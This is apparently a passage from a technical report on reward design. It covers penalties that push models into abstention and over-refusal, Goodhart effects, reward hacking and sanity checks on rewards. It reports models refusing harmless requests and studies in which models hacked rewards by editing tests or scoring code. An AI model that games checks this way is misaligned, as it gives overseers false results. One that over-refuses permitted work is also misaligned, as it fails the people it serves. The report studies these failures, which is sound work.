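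| Chance of being right | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −4.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.7 |
| Threshold for answering | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

With λ = 1, the model should answer the first two questions, and answering the third makes no difference. With λ = 3, it should answer only the first. With λ = 10, it should answer none of them, even though it would get the first right nine times out of ten.

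This is the break-even weight again, with a separate value for each question. A question is worth attempting only if a correct answer earns more than λ(1 − p)/p points. For the first question at λ = 10, that threshold is 1.11 points, slightly more than the 1 point a correct answer earns. Raising the penalty therefore makes the model stop answering questions one at a time, starting with the hardest.

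The rule also assumes that the model can estimate p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of success accurately. An underconfident model will abstain on questions it would usually get right.

### Grading that rewards guessing

With λ = 0, the threshold is zero, so the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why models hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined marked each response only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

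OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article on the same research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The added last column below gives each model's score per 100 questions at λ = 1.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

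Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini comes first, despite its 75 wrong answers. A penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts the other model first, and above about 0.85 points, a model that never answers scores higher than both. A penalty that corrects the incentive to guess can therefore also rank doing nothing first. With a penalty of one point per error (λ = 1), a better model could still outscore one that never answers by answering only the questions it was likely to get right.

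Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple way to reduce errors on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced the number of right answers as well as wrong ones, so a developer who cared about accuracy rankings would have a reason not to use it. They recommend stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when errors matter.

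### Two-valued and three-valued rewards

The same choice arises in training, where a two-valued reward treats abstention as a wrong answer and a three-valued reward places it between right and wrong. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, with a three-valued reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on other training data. Both used GRPO, which scores a group of attempts against each other.

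Each cell in the table gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order. The results of Wei and colleagues are averages over four question sets, and those of Gao and colleagues are for Natural Questions, a set of factual queries.

| Model and study | Before training | Two-valued | Three-valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wei and colleagues | 32 / 15 / 53 | 37 / 0 / 63 | 31 / 49 / 21 |
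| The same, with retrieved documents | 38 / 8 / 54 | 52 / 0 / 48 | 44 / 37 / 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gao and colleagues | 39 / 6 / 55 | 56 / 0 / 44 | 35 / 54 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Gao and colleagues | 23 / 33 / 45 | 37 / 0 / 63 | 12 / 83 / 5 |

The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers and eliminated abstention. In every row, the three-valued reward cut errors by more than half but produced fewer correct answers than the two-valued reward. In the last row, the model trained with it answered about one question in six.

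Whether the 83 per cent abstention rate is a fault depends on how bad errors are. Gao and colleagues propose rewarding abstention only when every attempt in the group fails. With this method, Qwen gave 26.3 per cent right answers and 24.2 per cent wrong ones. At λ = 1, its score is right minus wrong, or 2.1, compared with 6.8 for Qwen trained with the three-valued reward. The new method is better only if a wrong answer counts for less than about three-quarters of a right one. For Llama, however, the new method scored 26.0 and the three-valued reward 23.4. The three-valued reward therefore led to a policy that was worse by its own standard, which points to a fault in training.

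Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and abstention a, the model should answer when p, its probability of being right, is above (1 + a)/2. Values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for a set thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On CRAG, the question set used for training, Llama's abstention rate rose from 15.4 to 24.0 to 33.7 per cent as a increased. Errors fell from 26.9 to 19.4 to 15.8 per cent, and right answers from 57.7 to 56.6 to 50.5 per cent. The first increase in abstention removed few right answers, but the second removed more right answers than wrong ones.

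*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a different two-valued reward, which gives 1 point for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. Saying "I don't know" always scores 1, so constant abstention is an optimal policy. Yet the trained model, Qwen3-8B, abstained on only 55.2 per cent of questions in one test and 27.5 per cent in another. The paper argues that the easiest way to gain reward without changing the model much is to keep the confident answers and replace the doubtful ones with expressions of uncertainty. If so, the model stayed useful because training did not change it further, since nothing in the reward discouraged constant abstention.

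### How hard questions silence easy ones

The threshold applies to each question separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. A model that answers all four questions in the earlier table at λ = 3 has an average score of −0.6. The average would be 0 if it answered none and 0.15 if it answered only the first. Answering none therefore achieves four-fifths of the possible improvement, and the developer sees the average reward rise as the model stops answering.

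In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. They trained it on a mixture of easy and hard questions for which answering everything lost points on average, then tested it on 500 separate questions that it could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time.

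When the training was repeated without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median probability of answering an easy question stayed at 1 in all three runs. The penalties for hard questions had therefore taught the model to abstain on the easy ones too. In a single run with a larger model, the model abstained for about 6,000 steps before it began to answer again.

This also helps explain why the training in *TruthRL* did not collapse. Before training, Llama with retrieved documents got 48.8 per cent of the CRAG questions right and 43.5 per cent wrong, so answering gained points on average at λ = 1. By contrast, both models in Gao and colleagues' experiments began with more wrong answers than right ones. With the smallest batch of training data, the three-valued reward led to 100 per cent abstention, and learning stopped because all attempts then scored the same.

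*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) varies the penalty λ for wrong answers, using a model that starts with about 70 per cent accuracy. Answering everything breaks even at λ = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. Below this penalty, the model kept answering, even on most of the problems where its chance of success was too low to justify an answer. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, it still answered 94 per cent of problems, perhaps because its accuracy improved faster than it learned to abstain. At four times the break-even penalty, the model stopped answering within 80 steps in both runs, abstaining even on problems it had always solved before.

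Even a small penalty for wrong answers can cause excessive abstention if the algorithm rescales it. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports on models that search for evidence and then answer or abstain. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, a model should answer if its chance of being right is above 9 per cent. Under GRPO, however, abstention on answerable questions reached 61 to 79 per cent within 50 steps. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, as Chen and colleagues found for length penalties. Subtracting the group average without this division avoids the problem.

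Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns points for being right, plus a confidence score of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reporting 0.8 gives a confidence score of 0.96 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong, and the average score is highest when c equals the true chance of success. Only after training does the developer apply a threshold, hiding answers with confidence below it. The points for being right must have a weight above 1, or the model could increase its reward by getting hard questions wrong and accurately reporting low confidence.

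In their tests on the small model, this raised the share of answerable questions that passed the threshold from 47 per cent to about 80 per cent. They tested only short factual questions on one family of models, and did not test refusals in the model's own words. The approach also lets a developer change λ without retraining, whereas a model trained with one fixed penalty learns one threshold.

### Refusing harmless requests

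Over-refusal is a model's refusal of a harmless request, usually because the request resembles a harmful one. Benchmarks such as OR-Bench and XSTest collect such requests, and another model labels each response as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both kinds of refusal on 962 OR-Bench prompts and 214 XSTest prompts. Because the prompts are deliberately difficult, the refusal rates are much higher than a typical user would experience.

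Recent measurements of over-refusal vary widely. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that accept audio and finds over-refusal in all of them, with average rates of 66.2 per cent for Gemini-2.5 and 48.8 per cent for Qwen3-Omni. It also measures how often models answer harmful requests, since a model that answers everything would never over-refuse.

*RefusalBench* (2026) uses prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6 per cent. In the benign category, Opus refused 91.7 per cent and Sonnet 41.7 per cent. The counts imply that both models refused every prompt outside that category, so Opus's higher overall rate came entirely from refusing more harmless requests. The benign category has only 12 prompts, each tried five times, and refusal rates can depend heavily on the wording around a prompt. Amazon Nova Pro went from refusing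 0.6 per cent of all prompts to 86.7 per cent under one alternative framing.

A developer could reduce over-refusal by lowering the weight on harm, but the model might then give more harmful answers. Another option is a method such as Safe RLHF, which adjusts this weight during training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a different approach from OpenAI, a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for both direct answers and indirect help, such as a general explanation or a safer alternative.

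If the reward gives credit for partial help, a developer can penalise harm much more heavily before refusal becomes the best response. Suppose a response's reward is its helpfulness minus λ times the severity of any harm, and a refusal's reward is 0. A full answer to a borderline question has a helpfulness of 1 and a severity of 0.5, so refusing is better than answering fully if λ is above 2. A general explanation has a helpfulness of 0.6 and a severity of 0.05, so it is better than refusing until λ reaches 12.

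OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained in this way, was safer than its earlier model o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and substantially more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but controlled experiments also suggested that this training improves both safety and helpfulness. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

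### Refusing only some requests

Total refusal is easy to notice, but a model that declines only hard or sensitive requests can keep a good average score, because those requests are usually a small share of the total. If 30 requests in 1,000 concern biology, refusing all 30 raises the model's overall refusal rate by at most 3 percentage points but makes it useless for biology.

Some measures even improve as the model does less. The model in the earlier table averages 60 per cent accuracy on the questions it attempts if it answers all four, 80 per cent if it answers only the first two, and 90 per cent if it answers only the first. If it answers none, this accuracy is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

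In *Honesty Is a Race*, the run that still answered 94 per cent of problems was already abstaining selectively, on 11 per cent of the problems that the model had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training and 1 per cent of the rest. Selective abstention can also be what the designer wants. The model that Wei and colleagues trained abstained on 84.5 per cent of the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, compared with 24 per cent of the whole test.

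Abstention can also spread to subjects that the developer did not test. Wei and colleagues compared their method with R-Tuning, which teaches a model to say "I don't know" by giving it examples of questions it cannot answer. The Llama model trained with R-Tuning abstained on 18.5 per cent of CRAG questions when it had retrieved documents. It abstained on 91.3 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, although it had solved 83 per cent of the problems in that set before training.

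## Relation to proxy failure and reward hacking

A manager can use average waiting time, complaint counts and energy bills to assess a service, but none of these is what the manager ultimately wants. When a designer puts such a measure into a reward, it becomes a proxy objective, a stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure or write down. Researchers call that goal the true reward, even when nobody can state it exactly. A service that closes to avoid penalties scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward.

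Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start optimising it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated it and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. In reinforcement learning, the true reward often rises with the proxy at first, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports Goodhart effects across a wide range of simulated environments. A clinic that loses points for complaints could follow the same path, first reducing complaints by treating people better, then eliminating them by closing.

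### Two rewards that disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal definition of the problem. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. In symbols, there must be two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Suppose the operator of the two districts in the earlier example values each person served at 1 point and agrees with the designer about energy, risk and the gap between districts. The true reward then has a service weight of 1, while the proxy, which is the reward as the designer wrote it, has a service weight of 0.6. Switching from full service in both districts to shutdown raises the proxy from −1.4 to 0 but lowers the true reward from 5 to 0, so the proxy is hackable.

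The table gives the scores for this proxy and two others, all with a gap weight of 3.

| Policy | Proxy, weight 0.6 | Proxy, weight 0.7 | Proxy, weight 0.9 | True reward, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| B only | −5.4 | −4.8 | −3.6 | −3 |
| Both in full | −1.4 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 5 |

With a weight of 0.7, full service gets the highest score, but the proxy is still hackable because it ranks shutdown above serving A alone, even though serving A alone has the higher true reward. An agent that began by serving only A could therefore raise its score by shutting down.

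With a weight of 0.9, the proxy ranks all four policies correctly. But suppose the operator chooses at random each day, giving full service with probability 0.45 and serving only B otherwise. This policy averages −0.45 on the proxy, which is worse than shutdown, and 0.6 on the true reward, which is better. The two rewards therefore rank this policy and shutdown in opposite orders. A proxy is unhackable if no such pair of policies exists. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the agent can use any random policy, this happens only if the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as the best one doesn't change this result.

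By this standard, almost every practical reward is hackable, including many that would never cause a shutdown. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. A designer worried about inaction learns more from the break-even weight, which shows whether shutdown is the best policy.

### Leaving out what people value

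The operator's proxy included the right terms but gave them the wrong weights. Other rewards omit a term, which can be harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. But if the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though cleaning two rooms is worth more.

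*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that keeps optimising an incomplete proxy. People value several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them, but the proxy includes only some of these attributes. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the agent could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and get a better score.

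"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a content platform whose users benefit from four things: advertising revenue, good engagement, diverse content and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the platform starts with 1, 3, 6 and 7 units respectively, for a total of 17. The best possible total is 20, with 5 units of each. Maximizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, if amounts cannot be negative. The total falls to 14.1, although revenue and engagement both rise.

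A penalty fits this model if we restate it as a quantity to increase, such as money saved or accidents avoided. A clinic with a budget of 100 units can spend it on treatment or save it. If the reward counts only savings, the clinic saves all 100 units and treats nobody. The theorem does not apply to the two districts, however, because the operator's proxy omits nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that for the loss to have no limit, every sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable to people, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Service cannot fall below zero, so the direct loss from a shutdown is limited to what the service was worth. The indirect loss can be much larger, for example if a power grid shuts down and the reward omits the hospitals that depend on it.

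Inaction is also the safest choice in one version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the designer can switch the agent off. A designer who assumes the worst about what the agent will do to the omitted attributes should switch it off immediately, which guarantees no loss and no gain. This assumes that a switched-off agent leaves the world as it was, which is reasonable for a new machine that nobody relies on yet but not for a clinic with patients. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the result unsatisfying, and show that if the agent wastes no resources, the designer can do better by regularly updating the proxy to count whatever people currently care about most.

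### Proxies that work until someone optimises them

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a less demanding definition of reward hacking. It uses a base policy for comparison, such as the way human staff already run a service. A reward counts as a proxy only if it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

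This definition distinguishes between two kinds of shutdown. Suppose the true reward is the number of patients a clinic treats, and its staff have the three kinds of working day shown here.

| Day | Patients treated | Energy used | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Ordinary | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Good | 30 | 14 | 2 |
| Closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty for complaints is a proxy, because on days when the clinic is open, fewer complaints correlate with more patients treated. If an agent closes the clinic to avoid complaints, the correlation breaks down and the agent has hacked the reward. A penalty for energy also makes closing the best policy, but it isn't a proxy, because the clinic uses the most energy on the days when it treats the most patients. Closing to save energy is therefore the result of a bad reward and doesn't meet the definition of hacking.

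Whether inaction counts as hacking also depends on the base policy. If the clinic is new and the base policy is to treat nobody, inaction cannot be worse than the base policy, so it never counts as hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in several simulations. In one, an agent controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers, with short journey times as the true reward and average speed as the proxy. In another, the agent sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, with a proxy that ignores political costs. In a third, it gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes, with a proxy that puts the cost of insulin ahead of health. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher (less negative) is better.

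| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, kept close to the base policy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The insulin result resembles the failure in this report's title, because the cost penalty favours giving less of the treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues show that giving only slightly less insulin at each step can push blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

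The third row comes from subtracting a penalty for behaving differently from the base policy. The penalty is proportional to √χ², where χ² (chi-squared) compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. If a clinic's base policy closes it 1 per cent of the time, a policy that always closes it has a χ² of 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. If the base policy never closes the clinic, χ² is infinite, which rules out permanent closure. But if the base policy is idle, the penalty discourages the new policy from starting work. The designer must also choose the penalty's weight. The table uses the weight that gave the highest true reward, but a designer could not normally observe the true reward.

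### The car that stopped merging

Laidlaw and colleagues took these three simulations from an influential early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards to see how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. They used simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, along with Riverraid, a video game about flying a plane over a river. They sorted the flaws into three kinds, each of which can also favour inaction.

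| Flaw | Example from Pan and colleagues | Example that favours inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | A service weight below break-even |
| Wrong concept | Average speed instead of journey time | Average wait of those served, instead of access to care |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a junction | Waiting time that excludes people who give up and leave |

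In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agent became more capable. This happened in only one of the four cases with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the single case with wrong scope. With so few cases, these proportions may reflect which flaws the researchers chose.

In four of the five cases the change was sudden. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, a point at which a slightly larger neural network adopts a completely different strategy. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a busy highway, and the reward was average speed. Agents with small networks merged the cars, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road and never let them merge, which left their passengers stranded. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway could drive faster.

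Inaction here is a reward hack that designers could easily have missed, because higher speeds usually go with shorter journeys. Whether it formally counts as hacking depends on how we measure the correlation. Pan and colleagues compared whole runs by their own agents and found a negative correlation in this simulation, while Laidlaw and colleagues sampled individual moments of human-like driving and found a positive one.

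Some agents in Riverraid showed another kind of inaction. The agents earned reward for surviving and lost it for shooting, and some exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, so they never had to shoot.

### Whether capable agents hack more

Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed that three of these simulations are prone to hacking, but they did not repeat the comparison of network sizes. Later evidence about capability is mixed and comes mainly from language models.

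*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, a pattern that resembles a phase transition. Training also seems to matter. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases, while a sibling model with extra reinforcement learning did so in 13.9 per cent.

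By contrast, *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that stronger models had a smaller gap between their performance on visible tests and on hidden ones. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but no model's gap was zero. Some of the gap may reflect weak programming, since a model can fail hidden tests without trying to cheat. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found no significant trend in hacking over time, and a falling rate among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became more capable.

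These findings don't necessarily contradict Pan and colleagues, who kept each flawed reward fixed and trained larger networks on it. The coding benchmarks compare finished models that differ in many ways, including how well they understand what a user wants. A more capable model may guess the designer's intention better, while more training on the same flawed reward still pushes it towards exploiting the flaw.

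### Inaction compared with active hacking

The clearest recent examples of active hacking come from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models from several developers tasks in software development and AI research. Some models got very high scores by changing the tests or the scoring code, or by finding the stored answer that the scorer used to check their work. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make sure the instructions were clear. The models showed that they knew users would not want this behaviour, and disavowed it when asked.

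Telling a model not to hack its reward may not help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that hacking occurred in 80 per cent of cases with the original prompt and in 95 per cent with a prompt to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

To rewrite a scoring program, an agent needs enough skill to find the code, work out how it calculates the score and change it without causing an error. Doing nothing usually takes no skill, because the null action is available from the start of training. That is why all three of Li and Shi's penalty-only runs could collapse into inaction while their model was still poor at proving theorems. The merging cars are an exception, since only the larger networks learned to stop. Stopping benefited other cars, which may have made it harder to discover.

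Total inaction is also easier to notice. A clinic that treats nobody soon attracts attention, whereas a program that passes altered tests looks successful until somebody inspects it. But a designer who watches only the proxy can miss inaction too, as in the highway example, where average speed went up.

Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. For the merging cars, two of the three detectors flagged a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 53 and 55 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The third did so 71 per cent of the time. Counting the cars that merged would probably have worked better.

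Stronger optimisation makes inaction more likely if inaction scores highest, but it can't make a system any less active once the system is completely off. A system that hacks its reward by acting, however, can keep finding new loopholes, and each one may affect more of the system around it.

Either inaction or active hacking can be more harmful, depending on the situation. Inaction does little damage in a toy problem but a great deal if it leaves a patient without insulin. Active hacking gives people false results that they may rely on, such as faulty software with a perfect test score. It may also spread, as *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which training a model on minor hacks led to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

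### Is inaction reward hacking?

Broad definitions of reward hacking include doing nothing when that earns the highest reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines reward hacking as getting a high reward by exploiting a misspecified reward function, which covers a service that closes to avoid penalties. *EvalSafetyGap* counts neglect of unmeasured qualities as a form of reward hacking and notes that it can happen without malicious intent.

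*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment. The stopped cars gamed a signal, while the frozen plane depended on a bug in the game. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reserves "reward hacking" for exploits of the reward or measurement mechanism. It uses "specification gaming" for the wider category, in which an agent meets the literal objective without achieving the intended result. A factory that avoids accidents by closing belongs in the wider category, because its accident figures are accurate. A clinic that sends nine patients home and reports an average wait of zero is closer to hacking, because it exploits a flaw in the measure.

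*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with distinguishing reward hacking from ordinary misspecification. Their definition does little to separate the two, since almost every practical reward is hackable under it.

When an agent shuts down because its reward contains only penalties, there is a good case for calling the failure misspecification rather than hacking. The agent maximized the reward as written, and anyone who read the reward carefully could have predicted the result. "Hacking" suggests that the agent found a loophole, when the designer had forgotten to reward service. The case for calling a failure hacking is stronger when the reward had been a good guide to performance. For example, average speed was a sensible measure of traffic flow until the agent learned to raise it by parking.

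Laidlaw and colleagues' definition captures this difference best and helps a designer choose a repair. A reward that never tracked good service needs rewriting before anyone trains on it. If the reward did track good service, the designer can keep the agent close to the base policy and watch for the point where the correlation breaks down. Securing the scoring code, an obvious response to METR's findings, would not fix a reward that favors keeping the clinic closed.

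A learning trap is neither proxy failure nor reward hacking if the reward is correct. For example, an agent that learns to stay still in the continuous version of mountain car has failed to learn the task rather than found a flaw in the reward.

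## Telling a faulty reward from justified inaction

When a trained system does nothing, the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed, but inaction may also be the right choice. People avoid driving in a blizzard, and a self-driving car should be able to stay parked in one. A designer can answer much of this question before training by comparing inaction with a competent way of doing the job.

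The designer calculates the do-nothing policy's score on every term of the reward, then does the same for an active policy, such as a set of hand-written rules or the routine that human staff already follow. Informed people look at what each policy achieves, without seeing the scores, and choose between them. If the policy they choose has the lower score, the reward is wrong.

On an ordinary day, the clinic described earlier sees 25 patients, uses 12 units of energy and receives 5 complaints. Suppose the reward gives 0.4 points per patient and subtracts 0.5 per unit of energy and 1 per complaint.

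| Term | Closed | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 0 | 10 |
| Energy | 0 | −6 |
| Complaints | 0 | −5 |
| Total | 0 | −1 |

Almost anyone would choose the open clinic, but the closed one scores higher. Listing the terms separately also helps the designer see why. The closed clinic has a zero in every row, so no term in the reward counts the 25 people who went without treatment. The designer could add a penalty for unmet demand or raise the weight on patients above the break-even value of 11/25 (0.44).

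### Nine rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison on published rewards. They collected 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined 10 of them closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they wrote to the other papers' authors for the missing details.

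"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a definite problem: it includes hints about how to drive that may change the best policy, ranks outcomes in an order people would reject, tolerates too much or too little risk, or contains a loophole that trained agents exploit. The other four checks cover warning signs, namely missing terms, terms that count the same thing twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

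To check how the rewards rank outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They assumed that everyone would prefer leaving the car parked to a certain crash. Nine of the 10 publications gave enough detail to calculate both scores, and seven of those nine rewards scored the crash higher.

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give an example in which a car that crashes scores higher than a parked one. The first car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 point for crashing, so it scores 3, while the parked car scores 0. One of the seven published rewards gives up to 1 point per time step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision. Under that reward, a car that holds the top speed of 80 km/h for 20 steps and then crashes would finish with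 10 points.

These rewards rank inaction too low, the opposite of the fault in the clinic's reward, so a designer who looks only for idle systems would miss the problem.

### How much risk is worth taking

The two rewards that passed could still be too tolerant of risk, so Knox and colleagues added a third drive, in which the car reaches its destination safely. Let G be the total score of a drive and p the probability of arriving safely, with a crash otherwise. The indifference point is the value of p at which driving and staying parked have the same average score:

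G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a safe trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving and staying parked score the same on average when the probability p of a safe trip satisfies 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 5/6, or five safe trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km long and a crash happens halfway through, that is one crash every 55 km. A car that crashes less often than that scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

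One of the two rewards that passed is for crossing an intersection with a blocked view. It gives 1 point for a safe crossing and subtracts 10 for a collision. Without its small time penalty, its indifference point would be ten safe crossings per collision.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel between collisions when drunk. Under even the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these teenagers would still earn more by driving than by parking. The estimate is rough, since they multiplied the ordinary risk for this age group by 37, but an error there could hardly account for a factor of 2,000. One of the nine publications presented its task as a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

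A designer could fix this with a much larger collision penalty. In the example above, requiring 100,000 km between collisions would mean lowering the score for a crash from −50 to about −100,000. Knox and colleagues consider the objection that an agent that still drives badly would then correctly learn to stay parked, and so would never improve. To avoid this learning trap, they suggest starting training either with a policy that already drives fairly well or with a small collision weight that rises to its full value as the driving improves.

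They also argue that the true reward should not depend on how well the current policy performs. This is hard to dispute, because a crash is just as bad whether the policy driving the car is good or poor.

A weight that changes during training is a learning aid, and the designer should keep it separate from the statement of the system's purpose.

Few designers seem to distinguish a faulty reward from justified inaction. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. If a car stays parked because of poor training, a designer working this way may cut the collision penalty until the car moves, spoiling a reward that was correct.

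### Checking a whole ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the comparison from two outcomes to many. A person compares pairs of outcomes, the reward ranks the same pairs by expected return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two agree:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result runs from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

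With the same driving scores of 10, 0 and −50, a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. The gamble and the three original outcomes form six pairs. Someone who would rather stay parked than gamble orders one of those pairs differently from the reward, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

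In a study, 11 practitioners chose rewards that produced good policies 41 per cent more often when they had access to the coefficient. This is encouraging, though the group was small and the task was a simple test problem. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a 2026 follow-up, uses the same measure to learn rewards as well as tune them.

A reward that favours shutdown can still have a high coefficient, because every pair counts equally. Suppose people rank ten outcomes and put inaction last, while the reward puts inaction first and ranks the other nine correctly. The two rankings disagree on the 9 pairs that include inaction and agree on the other 36, so the coefficient is (36 − 9)/45, or 0.6, which looks like fair agreement. A designer should therefore check the pairs that include inaction separately.

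### Subtracting the score for inaction

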